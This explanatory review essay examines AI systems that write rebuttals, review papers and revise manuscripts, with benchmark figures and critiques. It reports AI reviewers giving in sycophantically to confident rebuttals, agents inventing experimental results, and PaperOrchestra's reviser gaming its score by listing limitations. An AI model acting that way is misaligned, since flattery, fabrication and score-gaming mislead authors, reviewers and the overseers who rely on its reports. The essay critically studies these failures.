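Some peer-review datasets store only the final score, so they can pair a review written before the rebuttal with a score given after it. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) reports that 29.7% of reviewers' overall scores changed after the rebuttal. When models predicted scores from the text of reviews, the mismatched scores made them look better than they were and changed which model ranked first.

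Developers have also tended to judge a generated rebuttal by how many words it shares with the authors' own, though shared wording is weak evidence that the facts are right. *Paper2Rebuttal* gives an example where a shallow paraphrase scored 6.96 on a standard measure of shared phrases, while a more detailed defence of the same paper scored 2.38.

Ruan and Gurevych's dataset, Re³Align, also includes the changes made to the paper itself. It covers 3,394 papers from the EMNLP 2024 conference and the journal *PeerJ*, and links 15,521 pairs of review comment and reply to the sentences the authors then edited. People checked 125 of these links and found that 86% were correct for EMNLP and 71% for *PeerJ*. The dataset leaves out replies without a linked edit, so it can't be used to measure how often authors break their promises.

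### Verifying before writing

*Paper2Rebuttal* aims to keep rebuttals free of invented experimental results and promises that go beyond the evidence. It attributes part of the problem to the usual training method, in which a model fine-tuned on past rebuttals sees many experimental results from other papers and learns to produce similar ones. Its system, RebuttalAgent, gathers evidence and makes a plan before writing.

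1. **Condensing the paper.** One agent splits the PDF into numbered paragraphs and another shortens them. A checker compares the short version with the original and sends back any passage that has lost a claim or changed its meaning.
2. **Separating the objections.** An agent breaks the reviews into single concerns. If two reviewers ask for comparisons with two different methods, the concerns stay separate, because the authors would have to run two experiments. Two differently worded questions about the same design choice become one.
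3. **Gathering evidence.** For each concern, the system finds the relevant passages in the short version and restores their full text. If the paper can't settle the matter, as in a dispute about novelty, the system searches arXiv and summarises what the authors could safely cite.
4. **Planning.** The system drafts an argument for each concern that existing results can answer. If a concern needs a new experiment, the system adds the experiment to a to-do list and must not write a result. The authors can then correct the plan.
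5. **Writing.** The last agent turns the plan into a formal reply and puts "TBD" wherever a result is still missing.

The test used 106 exchanges about 20 papers from ICLR 2023. Four models each wrote one set of rebuttals directly from the paper and reviews, and another through RebuttalAgent without help from an author. Gemini 3 Flash then rated every rebuttal from 0 to 5 on nine qualities. The table shows the average across all nine and the rating for strength of supporting evidence.

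| Model | Average, direct | Average, RebuttalAgent | Evidence, direct | Evidence, RebuttalAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.57 | 4.08 | 3.01 | 3.23 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.82 | 4.25 | 3.32 | 3.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.85 | 4.23 | 3.30 | 3.39 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.48 | 4.05 | 2.92 | 3.31 |

RebuttalAgent helped every model, most of all with specificity, where GPT-5 mini rose from 2.96 to 4.29. But evidence remained the lowest of the nine scores for all four models, partly because of how it is scored. Full marks require new quantitative results, a rigorous derivation or specific comparative data in the reply, while a promise without proof earns a 2. A system could therefore score higher by inventing a plausible result than by honestly writing "TBD". None of the nine scores measures whether the reply is true. The developers also didn't count invented results, with or without their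 system, so we can't tell from these scores how well it prevents them.

A smaller test with people is more informative. Nine researchers rated replies to 33 review comments on their own submissions to CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, without knowing which system had written each reply. Because they knew what work they had done, they could recognise an invented experiment. On a five-point scale for faithfulness and argument, they gave Gemini 3 Flash 2.88 when it wrote directly and 4.33 when it used RebuttalAgent. GPT-5 mini rose from 2.30 to 3.97. On the same replies, the AI judge's scores for argument quality rose much less, from 3.56 to 3.77 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 3.17 to 3.59 for GPT-5 mini. The two scales aren't identical, but the researchers may have noticed errors that the judge couldn't.

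Some of the published prompts and samples still leave room for invented results, which the system is meant to prevent. The prompt for the final draft forbids invented numbers, but its next rule refers to "speculative" experimental data marked with an asterisk. In one sample, a reviewer asks whether a proposition is mistaken. The system lists scatter plots and correlations as work still to do, but ends by describing a "strong positive correlation (r > 0.9)" in plots that nobody had made yet. An author would catch this by reading the plan carefully, but might miss it with only an hour left.

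### A reply that satisfies without answering

Another exchange in *Paper2Rebuttal* concerns a paper about several agents learning to act in a shared environment. The authors described the setting as non-Markovian, meaning that what happens next depends on the history as well as the current state. A reviewer objected that Equation 4 looked standard, couldn't tell "utility" from "reward", and asked for rigorous definitions and an explanation of how the two interact.

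Without its checker, RebuttalAgent replied with a glossary of five terms, two of which, "social graph" and "adversarial interaction", the reviewer hadn't mentioned. It defined utility as the expected return and expected return as the sum of future rewards, which left no real distinction between utility and reward. It described the setting as non-Markovian because the agents can't see the full state, and it didn't discuss Equation 4. Across the benchmark, replies written without the checker scored slightly higher for covering the reviewers' points (4.54 against 4.51), probably because long replies contain more of the words in the question.

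With the checker on, the reply contained two promises. The authors would define reward as the payoff for a single action and utility as the payoff for a whole strategy, and they would rewrite Equation 4 so that an agent's choice depends on its opponent's past actions as well as the current state.

This reply is much clearer, and many reviewers would accept it, but it doesn't settle whether the paper is right. If the authors' code already used the opponent's history, Equation 4 was a slip and the new version describes the method more accurately. If the code used only the current state, the reviewer had found a real error, and the new equation would describe a method that nobody had run. RebuttalAgent never sees the code, so it would write the same reply in both cases. The authors could answer the objection by showing which inputs the code uses. If it uses only the current state, they would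 have to drop the claim or run the experiments again.

### Keeping the author in the loop

Khatri and Patwardhan built a tool that lets authors make such decisions in small steps. It divides a review into comments and drafts a reply to each. If the author dislikes a draft, the tool shows its assessment of whether the reviewer's comment is flawed, what kind of flaw it has, and whether to refute the point, answer it, concede it or promise a change. The author can correct each part of the assessment before the tool redrafts the reply.

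They tested it with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, on 185 comments from 13 reviews of four papers. An AI judge compared the replies with the authors' real rebuttals:

| How the model wrote the reply | Factual correctness | Strength of refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rebuttal at once | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| One comment at a time | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| In steps, with its own decisions | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| In steps, with the right decisions supplied | 0.74 | 0.76 |

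Writing in steps did not make the model better at refuting reviewers. It made poor decisions, with an F1 score of 0.53 for recognising flawed comments and 0.16 for choosing how to respond. Supplying the right decisions more than doubled its refutation score.

No author took part in this comparison, however. The "right decisions" were labels that two annotators gave the comments after reading the authors' real rebuttals, and the judge then used the same rebuttals as its standard. A model told to contradict the reviewer wherever the authors did would be expected to score well for contradicting in the right places. This standard is also only sound if the authors were right, and they may not have been. In a separate trial, six researchers who used the tool gave it 4.25 out of 5 for saving time and 3.80 for willingness to use it for a real rebuttal.

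Ruan and Gurevych let the author supply content as well as decisions. Their system, REspGen, drafts a reply from the changes the author plans to make, an outline and a word limit. A second program scores the draft and suggests improvements, which REspGen uses to revise it. In experiments with five models, the author's input and the revision step both helped, although following the outline and word limit closely could reduce quality.

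One of their measures is especially useful for catching facts the model made up. It splits a reply into single facts and computes the share that the author's input or the original paper supports. In their example, a reviewer asks for a fuller introduction to the term "script evaluation", and the author supplies a definition to add. Every fact in the resulting reply has support, though the reply scores only 3 out of 5 for specificity and for how convincing it is. The measure would flag an error bar that the model made up, but not one that the author made up, because it treats the author's input as evidence.

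These experiments also simulated the author's input, using the edits that the real authors later made. The system therefore received information only about changes that reached the revised paper, whereas authors writing a conference rebuttal often don't yet know which of their plans will work out.

### How reviewers respond, human and AI

Human reviewers usually keep their scores after a rebuttal. In the reviews analysed for *From peer review nuances to best practices*, about 70% of overall scores stayed the same, and most changes were half a point.

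Evidence is only one reason reviewers change their scores. Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019), in *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, analysed more than 4,000 reviews and 1,200 author responses from ACL 2018, a conference on language processing. The best predictor of a changed score was how far the reviewer's initial score was from the other reviewers' scores. How convincing, specific or polite the reply was mattered much less, though it had some effect on borderline papers. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, also found that reviewers agreed more after rebuttals, especially on potentially high-quality submissions.

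*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) tested AI reviewers with different personas, run on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, on 1,963 submissions to ICLR 2025. Another agent, playing the author, wrote one rebuttal to all the reviews, and each reviewer could then respond once. The table shows F1 scores for predicting whether the conference accepted the paper. Human reviewers averaged 83.8.

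| Persona | Before the rebuttal | After the rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 71.9 | 63.6 |
| Pedagogical (stresses clear explanation) | 68.2 | 63.0 |
| Empiricist | 70.7 | 60.4 |

All three became less accurate after the rebuttal. They wrongly rejected fewer papers, but the increase in wrong acceptances outweighed this improvement. Sahu and colleagues suspect the cause is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the person they are talking to.

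The set-up supports that suspicion. The author agent had the manuscript, the reviews and a summary of related papers, but it couldn't run anything, so no rebuttal contained a new result. It could clear up misunderstandings, which would be a good reason to raise a score, but that should also have made the decisions more accurate. It could also propose to release code or add an ablation, and the reviewers may have given credit for experiments that hadn't been run. The ICLR reviewers had read real rebuttals, some with new results, but this difference can't explain the drop, because the AI reviewers lacked those rebuttals both before and after the simulated exchange.

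Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, found that a confident rebuttal with no new evidence raised AI reviewers' scores for 81% of papers and lowered none.

Experiments outside peer review suggest why this happens. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions for which another model had chosen a different answer. Models adopted the other answer more often when a user raised it as an objection to what they had just said than when they saw both answers side by side and judged which was more accurate. Detailed reasoning made them more likely to give in, even if its conclusion was wrong, and a casual remark persuaded them more than a formal critique.

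An AI reviewer that writes a review and then receives the rebuttal as the next message is in the same situation in which those models gave in most. Developers could instead start a new session and show the model the criticism and the reply side by side to compare. None of these studies tested this on real reviews, and their models were from 2024 and 2025. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), which also used multiple-choice questions, reports that sycophancy generally falls as models become more accurate, so the latest AI reviewers may resist better. But it is easier to hold firm on a question with one correct option than on a judgment about whether a paper is good enough.

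Developers can also use a simulated rebuttal to improve the review itself. In *DIAGPaper* (2026), an agent playing the author contests each criticism separately with evidence from the paper, for up to three rounds, and the system uses the result to filter out poorly supported criticisms. This could remove the common mistake of calling something missing when the paper contains it. But a reviewer agent that concedes too easily would also drop correct criticisms.

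Testing whether AI reviewers respond to evidence or to tone requires deciding which replies actually answer the objection. The benchmark in *Paper2Rebuttal* sorts past exchanges into resolved and unresolved by the reviewer's reaction, such as a raised score or a comment that all concerns are settled. Rebuttal Bench, a different benchmark with nearly the same name, forbids judging replies by that reaction. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), its tasks are built from the published reviews and rebuttals of real papers. For each part of an objection, the AI system under test must decide whether the reply resolved it, partly resolved it, left it unresolved or deflected it, and say what kind of evidence the authors gave.

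In several tasks, the authors ran a weaker test than the one the reviewer had asked for. In several others, a reviewer says in the second round that they are satisfied, and the system is instructed not to accept this as proof. By that standard, the promise to rewrite Equation 4 would not resolve the objection until the authors showed what their code does.

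## Does a paper improve when AI feedback leads only to rewriting?

Many AI systems can revise only a paper's text, unlike AppliedScientist, which can also run new experiments. Rewriting improves a paper if it makes sound work easier to follow. But most studies of text-only revision measure improvement by having an AI score the paper again, and that score can rise for other reasons.

### A conference run by language models

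*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference in which language models write, review and revise papers. The simulation started with 100 real ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten machine-learning topics. For each submission, a research agent used its keywords to write a competing paper on the same subject. The agent searched the literature, generated ideas and picked the best one, planned the experiments, and wrote the paper section by section in the ICLR format.

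The agent predicted the results of its experiments and reported them as findings, without running the experiments. Li and colleagues explain that real experiments would have been slow and expensive, and that they wanted to study the reviewer, not build a perfect researcher. They capped the predictions so that no AI-written paper could report a bigger gain over earlier methods than its human counterpart did.

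Li and colleagues built their review agent on the AgentReview simulator, with GPT-5.5 in every role. Its three reviewers score a paper from 1 to 10 before and after the rebuttal, and the area chair adds a seventh score. The simulated conference accepts the paper if these seven scores average at least 6. Otherwise a language model revises the paper to address the reviews and resubmits it, for up to six rounds.

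On a test set of 100 ICLR submissions, half of them accepted, the review agent's verdict matched the real decision 80% of the time. The test was easier than real reviewing because it left out most borderline cases: the accepted papers had human scores of 6 to 9 and the rejected ones 1 to 4.

The scores can also contradict the reviews. In a sample that Li and colleagues published, a reviewer gives a paper on the fairness of language models a 4. The simulated author promises more analysis and more datasets. The reviewer replies that the gaps remain, "leading to a reduction in the overall rating", but raises the score to 5.

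### Papers without experiments scored higher

All three models that Li and colleagues tried as reviewers preferred the AI-written papers on average:

| Reviewer | Score, human papers | Score, AI-written papers | Human papers accepted | AI-written papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

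Li and colleagues then asked 13 people with graduate training in computer science, three of them co-authors of the study, to compare 15 of the matched pairs without knowing who had written which paper. Two people judged each pair. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of the judgements and the AI-written paper in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

This check is weaker than it looks. The 15 pairs were the ones in which the AI reviewer's scores most favoured the AI-written paper, by about 0.8 points on average. Any reviewer makes errors in both directions, and choosing the largest gaps in one direction tends to select errors in that direction, so people would probably have disagreed with the AI reviewer on these pairs even if it had no bias. The sample is also small. The percentages correspond to 17 judgements against 10, and a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter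 of the time if the judges had no preference.

For this check, Li and colleagues removed figures, appendices and references to hide who had written each paper. This may have made the human papers in particular look incomplete, so the judges might have preferred the human papers more strongly had they seen the full versions.

Whatever effect the selection had, trained readers preferred a paper whose results nobody had measured in a third of the judgements. They saw only the manuscripts, so they had no more chance than GPT-5.5 of noticing that the experiments had never been run.

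### Favouritism or leniency?

Li and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers favour AI-written papers over comparable human ones. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean examined a similar pattern in real reviews and found a different explanation. They classed a paper or review as AI-assisted if its vocabulary suggested that a language model had produced more than 15% of the text. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, AI-assisted reviews gave human-written papers 0.25 points more than human reviews did. This gap was about 0.38 points wider for AI-assisted papers, so AI-assisted reviews appeared to favour them.

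But the two groups of papers differ in more than their wording, so Sharma and colleagues took 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review and compared each paper's two scores. The bonus fell to 0.096 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.058). They also set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper and used its score as a measure of quality. Among papers of similar quality, the bonus ranged from −0.09 to +0.37 and was never statistically significant.

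The reason seems to be that AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers. Where the set-aside review gave a score of 3 or less, AI-assisted reviews were 0.4 to 0.5 points more generous than human ones, and the gap shrank to almost nothing for better papers. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest, so they benefited from this leniency more often. AI-assisted reviews could still favour AI-assisted papers in the strongest group, where the bonus of 0.37 may be real, but that group contained just 29 AI-assisted papers.

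Reviews written entirely by a model were even more lenient. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, review papers, it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, regardless of how human reviewers had rated them.

Leniency can explain only part of the result in *LLM-REVal*. A reviewer that gives every paper a similar score narrows the gap between weak and strong papers, but it doesn't rank the weak ones higher. If the AI-written papers were weaker, something else must have raised their scores above those of the human papers, such as their style or their tidy invented results. The two studies also cover different kinds of paper. The AI-assisted papers at ICLR were mostly human research with some AI wording, while a model produced everything in the simulated ones. Li and colleagues matched papers by topic but not by quality.

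### Changing only the words

Li and colleagues tested the effect of style separately from content by having a language model rewrite human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the reported results. With 40% of the text polished, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. That is just below the acceptance threshold of 6, but would be enough to get some borderline papers accepted. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, that rewriting 60 ICLR 2026 papers raised their AI scores by 0.45 points on average.

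Part of the gain may come from making the papers resemble AI-written ones. The AI-written papers in *LLM-REVal* were shorter than the human ones (about 4,600 words against 5,500), had a more varied vocabulary, and used fewer subordinate clauses. All three features correlated weakly with higher scores (at most 0.28 in absolute value). Polishing moved the human papers towards this style.

### Why low scores rise on their own

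Another problem with the revision rounds in *LLM-REVal* is that Li and colleagues revised papers that had received low scores, and such papers tend to score higher the second time even if nobody changes a word. This is called regression to the mean. A low score is partly due to the paper and partly to bad luck, such as a reviewer who focused too much on one weakness, and the bad luck usually doesn't repeat.

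The size of the effect depends on *r*, the correlation between two scorings of the same papers:

expected second score = average + *r* × (first score − average)

Suppose papers average 5.4, the correlation *r* between scores on two readings is 0.5, and an editor selects papers that scored 5.0. Their expected score on a second reading is 5.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 5.2, a gain of 0.2 without any revision. The expected gain would be zero if *r* were 1, and 0.4 if *r* were 0.

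Human reviewing is noisy enough for this to matter. In a 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two committees independently judged the same papers. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted, and accepted about 15% of those that the other rejected.

Scores from a single AI rating can be noisy too. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, rated 11,513 papers from their abstracts alone, and *r* was only 0.363. Better design makes scores more consistent. In *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), scores from a system called AIPR varied only a quarter as much between identical runs as those from a bare prompt. The review agent in *LLM-REVal* uses a much stronger model and averages seven scores, so its *r* is probably well above 0.363.

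The table compares the average first-round score of all 100 papers of each kind with the scores of the papers that Li and colleagues revised. All three models had scored the revised human papers below 6.

| Reviewer | Papers | All papers, round 1 | Revised papers, before | Revised papers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Human | 5.44 | 4.99 | 5.29 |
| GPT-5.5 | AI-written | 5.77 | 5.37 | 5.80 |
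| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Human | 5.69 | 5.21 | 5.47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | AI-written | 5.86 | 5.73 | 6.00 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Human | 5.65 | 5.77 | 6.04 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | AI-written | 5.79 | 5.65 | 5.92 |

GPT-5.5's scores for the human papers rose by 0.30. Regression to the mean alone would produce a rise of 0.28 if *r* were 0.363, or 0.09 if *r* were 0.8. Its true effect is probably closer to 0.09, because a paper that three different models mark down is more likely to be weak than to have scored low by chance.

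But regression to the mean can bring a group back only as far as the average of all papers, and in four of the six rows the revised papers ended above that average. So revision probably did raise some of the scores. The Gemini row for human papers is odd, because those papers were chosen for scoring below 6, yet their average "before" score was higher than the average of the whole set, which included many papers that scored 6 or more. Those "before" scores may come from a fresh round of scoring.

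*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) put 984 computational-linguistics papers through ten rounds of AI review and cosmetic editing, and rescored the unedited originals as a control. After the editing, 36% of the papers scored higher than at the start and 22% scored lower. Of the unedited papers, 27% scored higher and 28% lower. The editing therefore had an effect, but about three quarters as many papers scored higher without it.

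The unedited papers' scores didn't rise, even among the third that had been rejected. Regression to the mean tends to raise the scores of papers chosen because the same noisy reviewer had scored them low, but people, not that reviewer, had rejected these papers.

The rules of *LLM-REVal* also favour repeated attempts, because a paper leaves the simulation as soon as it passes and a rejected one gets another try. If a paper had a 20% chance of passing in each round, and the rounds were independent, it would have a 74% chance of passing at least once in six rounds. The simulated conference eventually accepted every AI-written paper.

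### Criticisms that disappeared without a fix

Li and colleagues compared 22 papers with their revised versions to find out whether the revisions addressed the reviewers' objections. GPT-5 identified the criticisms that appeared in reviews of the original but not in reviews of the revision. Two people then read the relevant paragraphs in both versions and judged whether the revision had addressed each criticism.

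Of these 230 criticisms, 56 called for something that rewriting can't supply, such as a new baseline or a new model. The revisions addressed 81 of the other 174 (46.6%). Li and colleagues consider this consistent with the higher scores.

None of the 230 criticisms appeared in the second review, although the revisions had addressed only 81 of them. The other 149, about two thirds, disappeared without a fix, including a request for a baseline that was still missing. An AI reviewer apparently raises different objections each time it reads a paper, so an author can't assume that an objection has been answered because the next review doesn't repeat it.

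The 46.6% also covers only the fixable criticisms that Li and colleagues found had disappeared. Those that came up again were presumably less likely to have been fixed, so the revisions probably fixed a smaller share of all fixable criticisms.

The reviser may also have addressed some criticisms by making up information. Reviewers often criticize papers for leaving out details of their methods, and the reviser had no access to the human authors' code or notes. It was prompted to follow the reviewer's suggestions and keep the style consistent, but its prompt didn't include a rule against making up a missing setting. The two judges could see that a revised paper now gave the setting, but not whether the authors had used it.

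### Papers about limitations

Some human papers still had low scores after six rounds. Most of these exposed a weakness or risk in existing models, for example by testing them for bias or showing how to bypass their safeguards. GPT-5.5 gave this group an average score of 5.00 before revision and 4.75 after five revisions. Yet human reviewers had given the papers average scores between 4.5 and 6.5, and ICLR had accepted several of them.

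Li and colleagues picked these papers because their scores stayed low, so the flat scores alone are weak evidence. A better test paired each paper about limitations with a paper that had the same human score but proposed a new method. Among the AI reviewers, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro scored the papers about limitations 0.48 points lower, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.31 points lower.

A third test counted negative words in abstracts. Human-written papers with more of these words got lower scores, while AI-written papers with more of them got higher scores, and their abstracts stayed upbeat throughout. The word list is crude, since it includes "sparsity" and "sensitivity", which are often neutral technical terms. Li and colleagues suspect that training models to respond positively makes them mark down papers that dwell on harms and failures.

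If so, an author who revises to please an AI reviewer has a reason to make unfavorable results sound better. The invented classifier paper could face a similar penalty after Reply C, when it no longer claims to beat the baseline.

### Rewriting for citations

In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to limit rewriting to presentation. Their system searches for a rubric (a list of qualities to score) that predicts how often other researchers will cite a paper, then rewrites papers to score well on that rubric rather than on an ordinary review.

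To find the rubric, one language model proposes a list of qualities and another scores papers on each. A statistical model then uses those scores to predict each paper's citations a year after publication. The system keeps the rubric with the smallest prediction error, modifies it and repeats the process. The data covered 26,707 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS and included only citations that the search engine Semantic Scholar classifies as influential.

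The best rubric's predictions were off by 1.92 citations on average, compared with nearly 5 for predictions from human reviewers' scores. But the average paper in the data had only 2.07 such citations, so guessing zero every time would have been off by 2.07 on average. Zhao and colleagues also report an error of 5.3 for always guessing the average. That isn't possible if the average is 2.07, because the error can't exceed twice the average. The test papers may have had more citations than the rest of the data. Until that is clear, it is hard to tell how well the rubric predicts citations.

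In the revision stage, a reviewer model scores the paper on the rubric and comments on it. A rewriter model then proposes edits, each replacing one exact passage with another. The system scores the new version, keeps the best version so far, and repeats the process for up to 120 steps. Software blocks edits to tables, and the prompt forbids the rewriter from changing experimental results.

| Human verdict on the original | Score gain, o3 | Score gain, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
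|---|---|---|
| Borderline | +3.33 | +2.86 |
| Clear reject | +2.98 | +3.34 |

Papers that reviewers had clearly accepted gained less, 1.67 with o3. Zhao and colleagues conclude that rewriting works best on borderline papers, whose problems are more often in the presentation. The gains don't clearly support this, since clearly rejected papers gained about as much as borderline ones, and more with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If rewording can raise the score of a paper with a failed method that much, the score depends heavily on the wording.

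The procedure also inflates the gains, because keeping the highest of many noisy scores favors versions that scored well by luck, just as choosing low-scoring papers favors those that scored badly by luck. If 120 versions were equally good and their scores varied at random, the highest score would be about two and a half standard deviations above the average.

The comparison by human readers doesn't have this problem, because the readers took no part in choosing the winning version. Zhao and colleagues showed 364 unlabelled pairs of original and revised papers to people who had a PhD in machine learning or were working towards one. Three people judged each pair, and the majority preferred the revised paper in 287 cases (79%). The revised papers received 813 of the 1,092 individual votes (74%). This is the best evidence here that rewriting alone can make papers better to read, especially since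 most of the originals came from leading conferences and were already well written.

The comparison doesn't show that the revised papers were still accurate. The readers had only the two manuscripts, so they could easily prefer a smooth sentence that slightly misdescribes a method to a clumsy one that gets it right. Blocking edits to tables protects the numbers there, but not the numbers in the running text or the description of what the authors did. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the science is unchanged, and that the rewriter may have introduced subtle errors.

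The score is unlikely to reveal such errors. *PaperAnchor* (2026) planted five wrong numbers in the prose of each of 60 papers. More than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one of them, but the errors lowered the score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For two of the three reviewer models, the drop was smaller than the difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper.

### A reviser that may not mention limitations

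Google's PaperOrchestra writes a whole paper from a summary of the idea and a log of the experiments, then revises it using simulated reviews. If a reviewer objects to "incremental novelty", the instructions published in *PaperOrchestra* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) require the revising agent to rewrite the introduction and related-work section to contrast the paper more explicitly with earlier research.

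Rewriting is a good answer to the objection that an idea is only a small step if the idea is new and the first draft failed to explain why. If the idea really is a small step, rewriting doesn't change that and makes the objection harder to raise. The agent gets the same instruction in both cases.

Other instructions help keep the paper faithful to the experiments. The agent must check every number against the experimental log. It must ignore requests for experiments that aren't in the log, because Song and colleagues feared that it would otherwise invent results or promise work that nobody would do.

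The agent must also never state a limitation. In early tests, it had learned to raise its score by listing missing baselines as limitations, which didn't improve the paper. Song and colleagues introduced the ban so that the agent would improve the text instead. But disclosing a missing baseline makes a paper more honest, so the ban prevents this exploit by keeping true statements out of the paper.

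Revision raised the simulated acceptance rate by 19 percentage points for CVPR-format papers and 22 points for ICLR-format papers, and raised overall scores by 0.88 and 1.61 respectively. The system keeps a new version only if its score rises, or stays level without a net loss on the separate criteria, so the final score was very unlikely to fall. AI judges comparing the drafts side by side preferred the revised one in about 80% of cases and never preferred the original. Song and colleagues attribute the improvement to corrections of clarity and presentation.

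Under these rules, the agent revising the classifier paper would have to ignore the reviewer's question about how much the accuracy varies, because the log contains only one run of each system. Even Reply A's phrase "in a single run" might count as stating a limitation. The revised paper could still claim that the new method "outperforms the baseline", and every number in it would match the log.

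## Does a paper improve more when the reviser can run experiments?

A reviser that has a paper's code can answer objections that a reviser limited to rewriting the text has to work around. For example, it can repeat the classifier's training runs, as in Reply C. The revising agent in AppliedScientist, called the scientist, can also run experiments. Vats and colleagues gave it 30 papers with their code, and it revised each paper five times in response to criticism.

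### Thirty papers, five rounds

The papers were 30 ICLR submissions, 25 rejected and five accepted as borderline cases. Twelve were about language processing, and the rest covered computer vision, graph learning, time series and reinforcement learning. Every paper had public reviews and public code that ran on a single GPU. Vats and colleagues also preferred papers whose human reviewers had roughly agreed. Many rejected papers have no usable code or need far more computing power, so these were probably easier to revise than most.

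In each round, the scientist receives the current manuscript, the code and a list of criticisms. It can search the literature, edit the code, reproduce results, add baselines or ablations, and then update the text. It must leave the paper's central contribution alone and record as unresolved any criticism that could only be met by replacing it. The scientist keeps every earlier draft, result and review, while the reviewer sees only the latest manuscript.

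Vats and colleagues compared three sources of criticism:

| Condition | Criticism used for the first revision | Criticism used for the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Human start | The reviews from ICLR | A new AI review of the latest version |
| AI start | An AI review of the original | A new AI review of the latest version |
| Self-revision | A prompt telling the scientist to review its own paper | The same prompt each time |

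The scientist could run experiments in all three conditions, so the comparison measures the value of a reviewer's criticism, not of experiments. Measuring the value of experiments would take a fourth condition, in which the scientist got the same reviews but could only rewrite. Without it, the evidence that experiments help comes from what the scientist fixed and from comparisons with other studies.

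Five rounds took about nine hours per paper and cost about $65, mostly for the scientist's use of language models. The full set cost about $2,000, and Vats and colleagues say they stopped at 30 papers because of the expense.

### Which criticisms the scientist resolved

Vats and colleagues divided the reviewers' criticisms into execution weaknesses, such as a missing baseline, weak evidence or unclear writing, and idea weaknesses, such as too little novelty or significance. The scientist resolved 128 of 150 execution weaknesses (85.3%) and 2 of 18 idea weaknesses (11.1%).

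The first figure is high, but clearer writing and a new baseline both count as fixing execution, and Vats and colleagues don't report how many of the 128 needed an experiment. They also don't explain how they decided that a weakness was resolved. If they counted a weakness as resolved when the next review didn't mention it, the figure is too high, because criticisms can disappear without a fix, as most did in LLM-REVal.

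The second figure is partly a result of the rules, which don't let the scientist replace the central contribution, even though that is the only way to meet many objections to novelty. Some of these objections could also have been false, and no revision should satisfy those, so Vats and colleagues examined the 17 that remained in the final reviews. The 14 that cited specific earlier work held up, as described earlier. Of the other three, two no longer included citations by the final round and one concerned a claim within the paper itself.

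How much fixing execution helps depends on why papers are rejected. Vats and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify the criticisms of 500 other rejected ICLR papers. It attributed 48% of the rejections to execution, 35% to the idea and 17% to both. If that is right, even fixing execution perfectly would leave about half of rejected papers with an objection to their idea.

### One paper that became more accurate

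A sample review published by Vats and colleagues most clearly shows what new experiments can add. The original paper, by Gorka Abad and colleagues, is about backdoor attacks on image models, in which an attacker poisons a model's training data so that the model fails whenever a trigger appears in its input. In the paper's attack, the trigger covers 10% of the input, and the attack's strength is the resulting loss of image quality.

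The revised version identifies a flaw in this measure. The trigger hides part of the image, so quality drops even for a model that nobody has attacked. On a standard scale of image quality, a clean model scored 22.76 without the trigger and 15.84 with it, while an attacked model scored 5.37 with the trigger. Of the total loss of 76.4%, the hidden pixels account for 30.4 percentage points and the attack for 46.0. Finding this required running a clean model on images with the trigger, which a rewriter could not do. As with Reply C, the correction makes the reported effect smaller and more accurate.

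The same revision added claims with weaker evidence. It presents a detection method that worked perfectly on the attack, but only in a test of 15 inputs. It also reports that the attack carries over strongly to unpoisoned tasks. The scientist had built those test tasks from a single image collection, whereas an earlier test on the tasks' own datasets had found "small or almost no degradation". The AI reviewer noticed both problems and some inconsistent numbers across sections, but still gave the paper 6 out of 10 and recommended accepting it.

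### How much comes from picking the best score

Vats and colleagues summarise the human-start condition by comparing each paper's original score with the highest score that any of its revisions received. Under AppliedScientist's own reviewer, the originals averaged 5.37 and the best revisions averaged 6.53. Twelve of the 30 originals scored at least 6, as did the best revision of every paper.

As in APRES, part of that gain comes from keeping the highest of several noisy scores. Suppose a paper's quality stays the same and its five scores differ only by normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The highest will then be, on average, 1.16σ above the paper's true score. The original is scored only once, so its score doesn't have this upward bias.

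| Standard deviation of one score | Expected gain from picking the best of five |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 1.0 | 1.16 |

Picking the best score would produce half the reported gain if the standard deviation were 0.5, and all of it if the standard deviation were 1.

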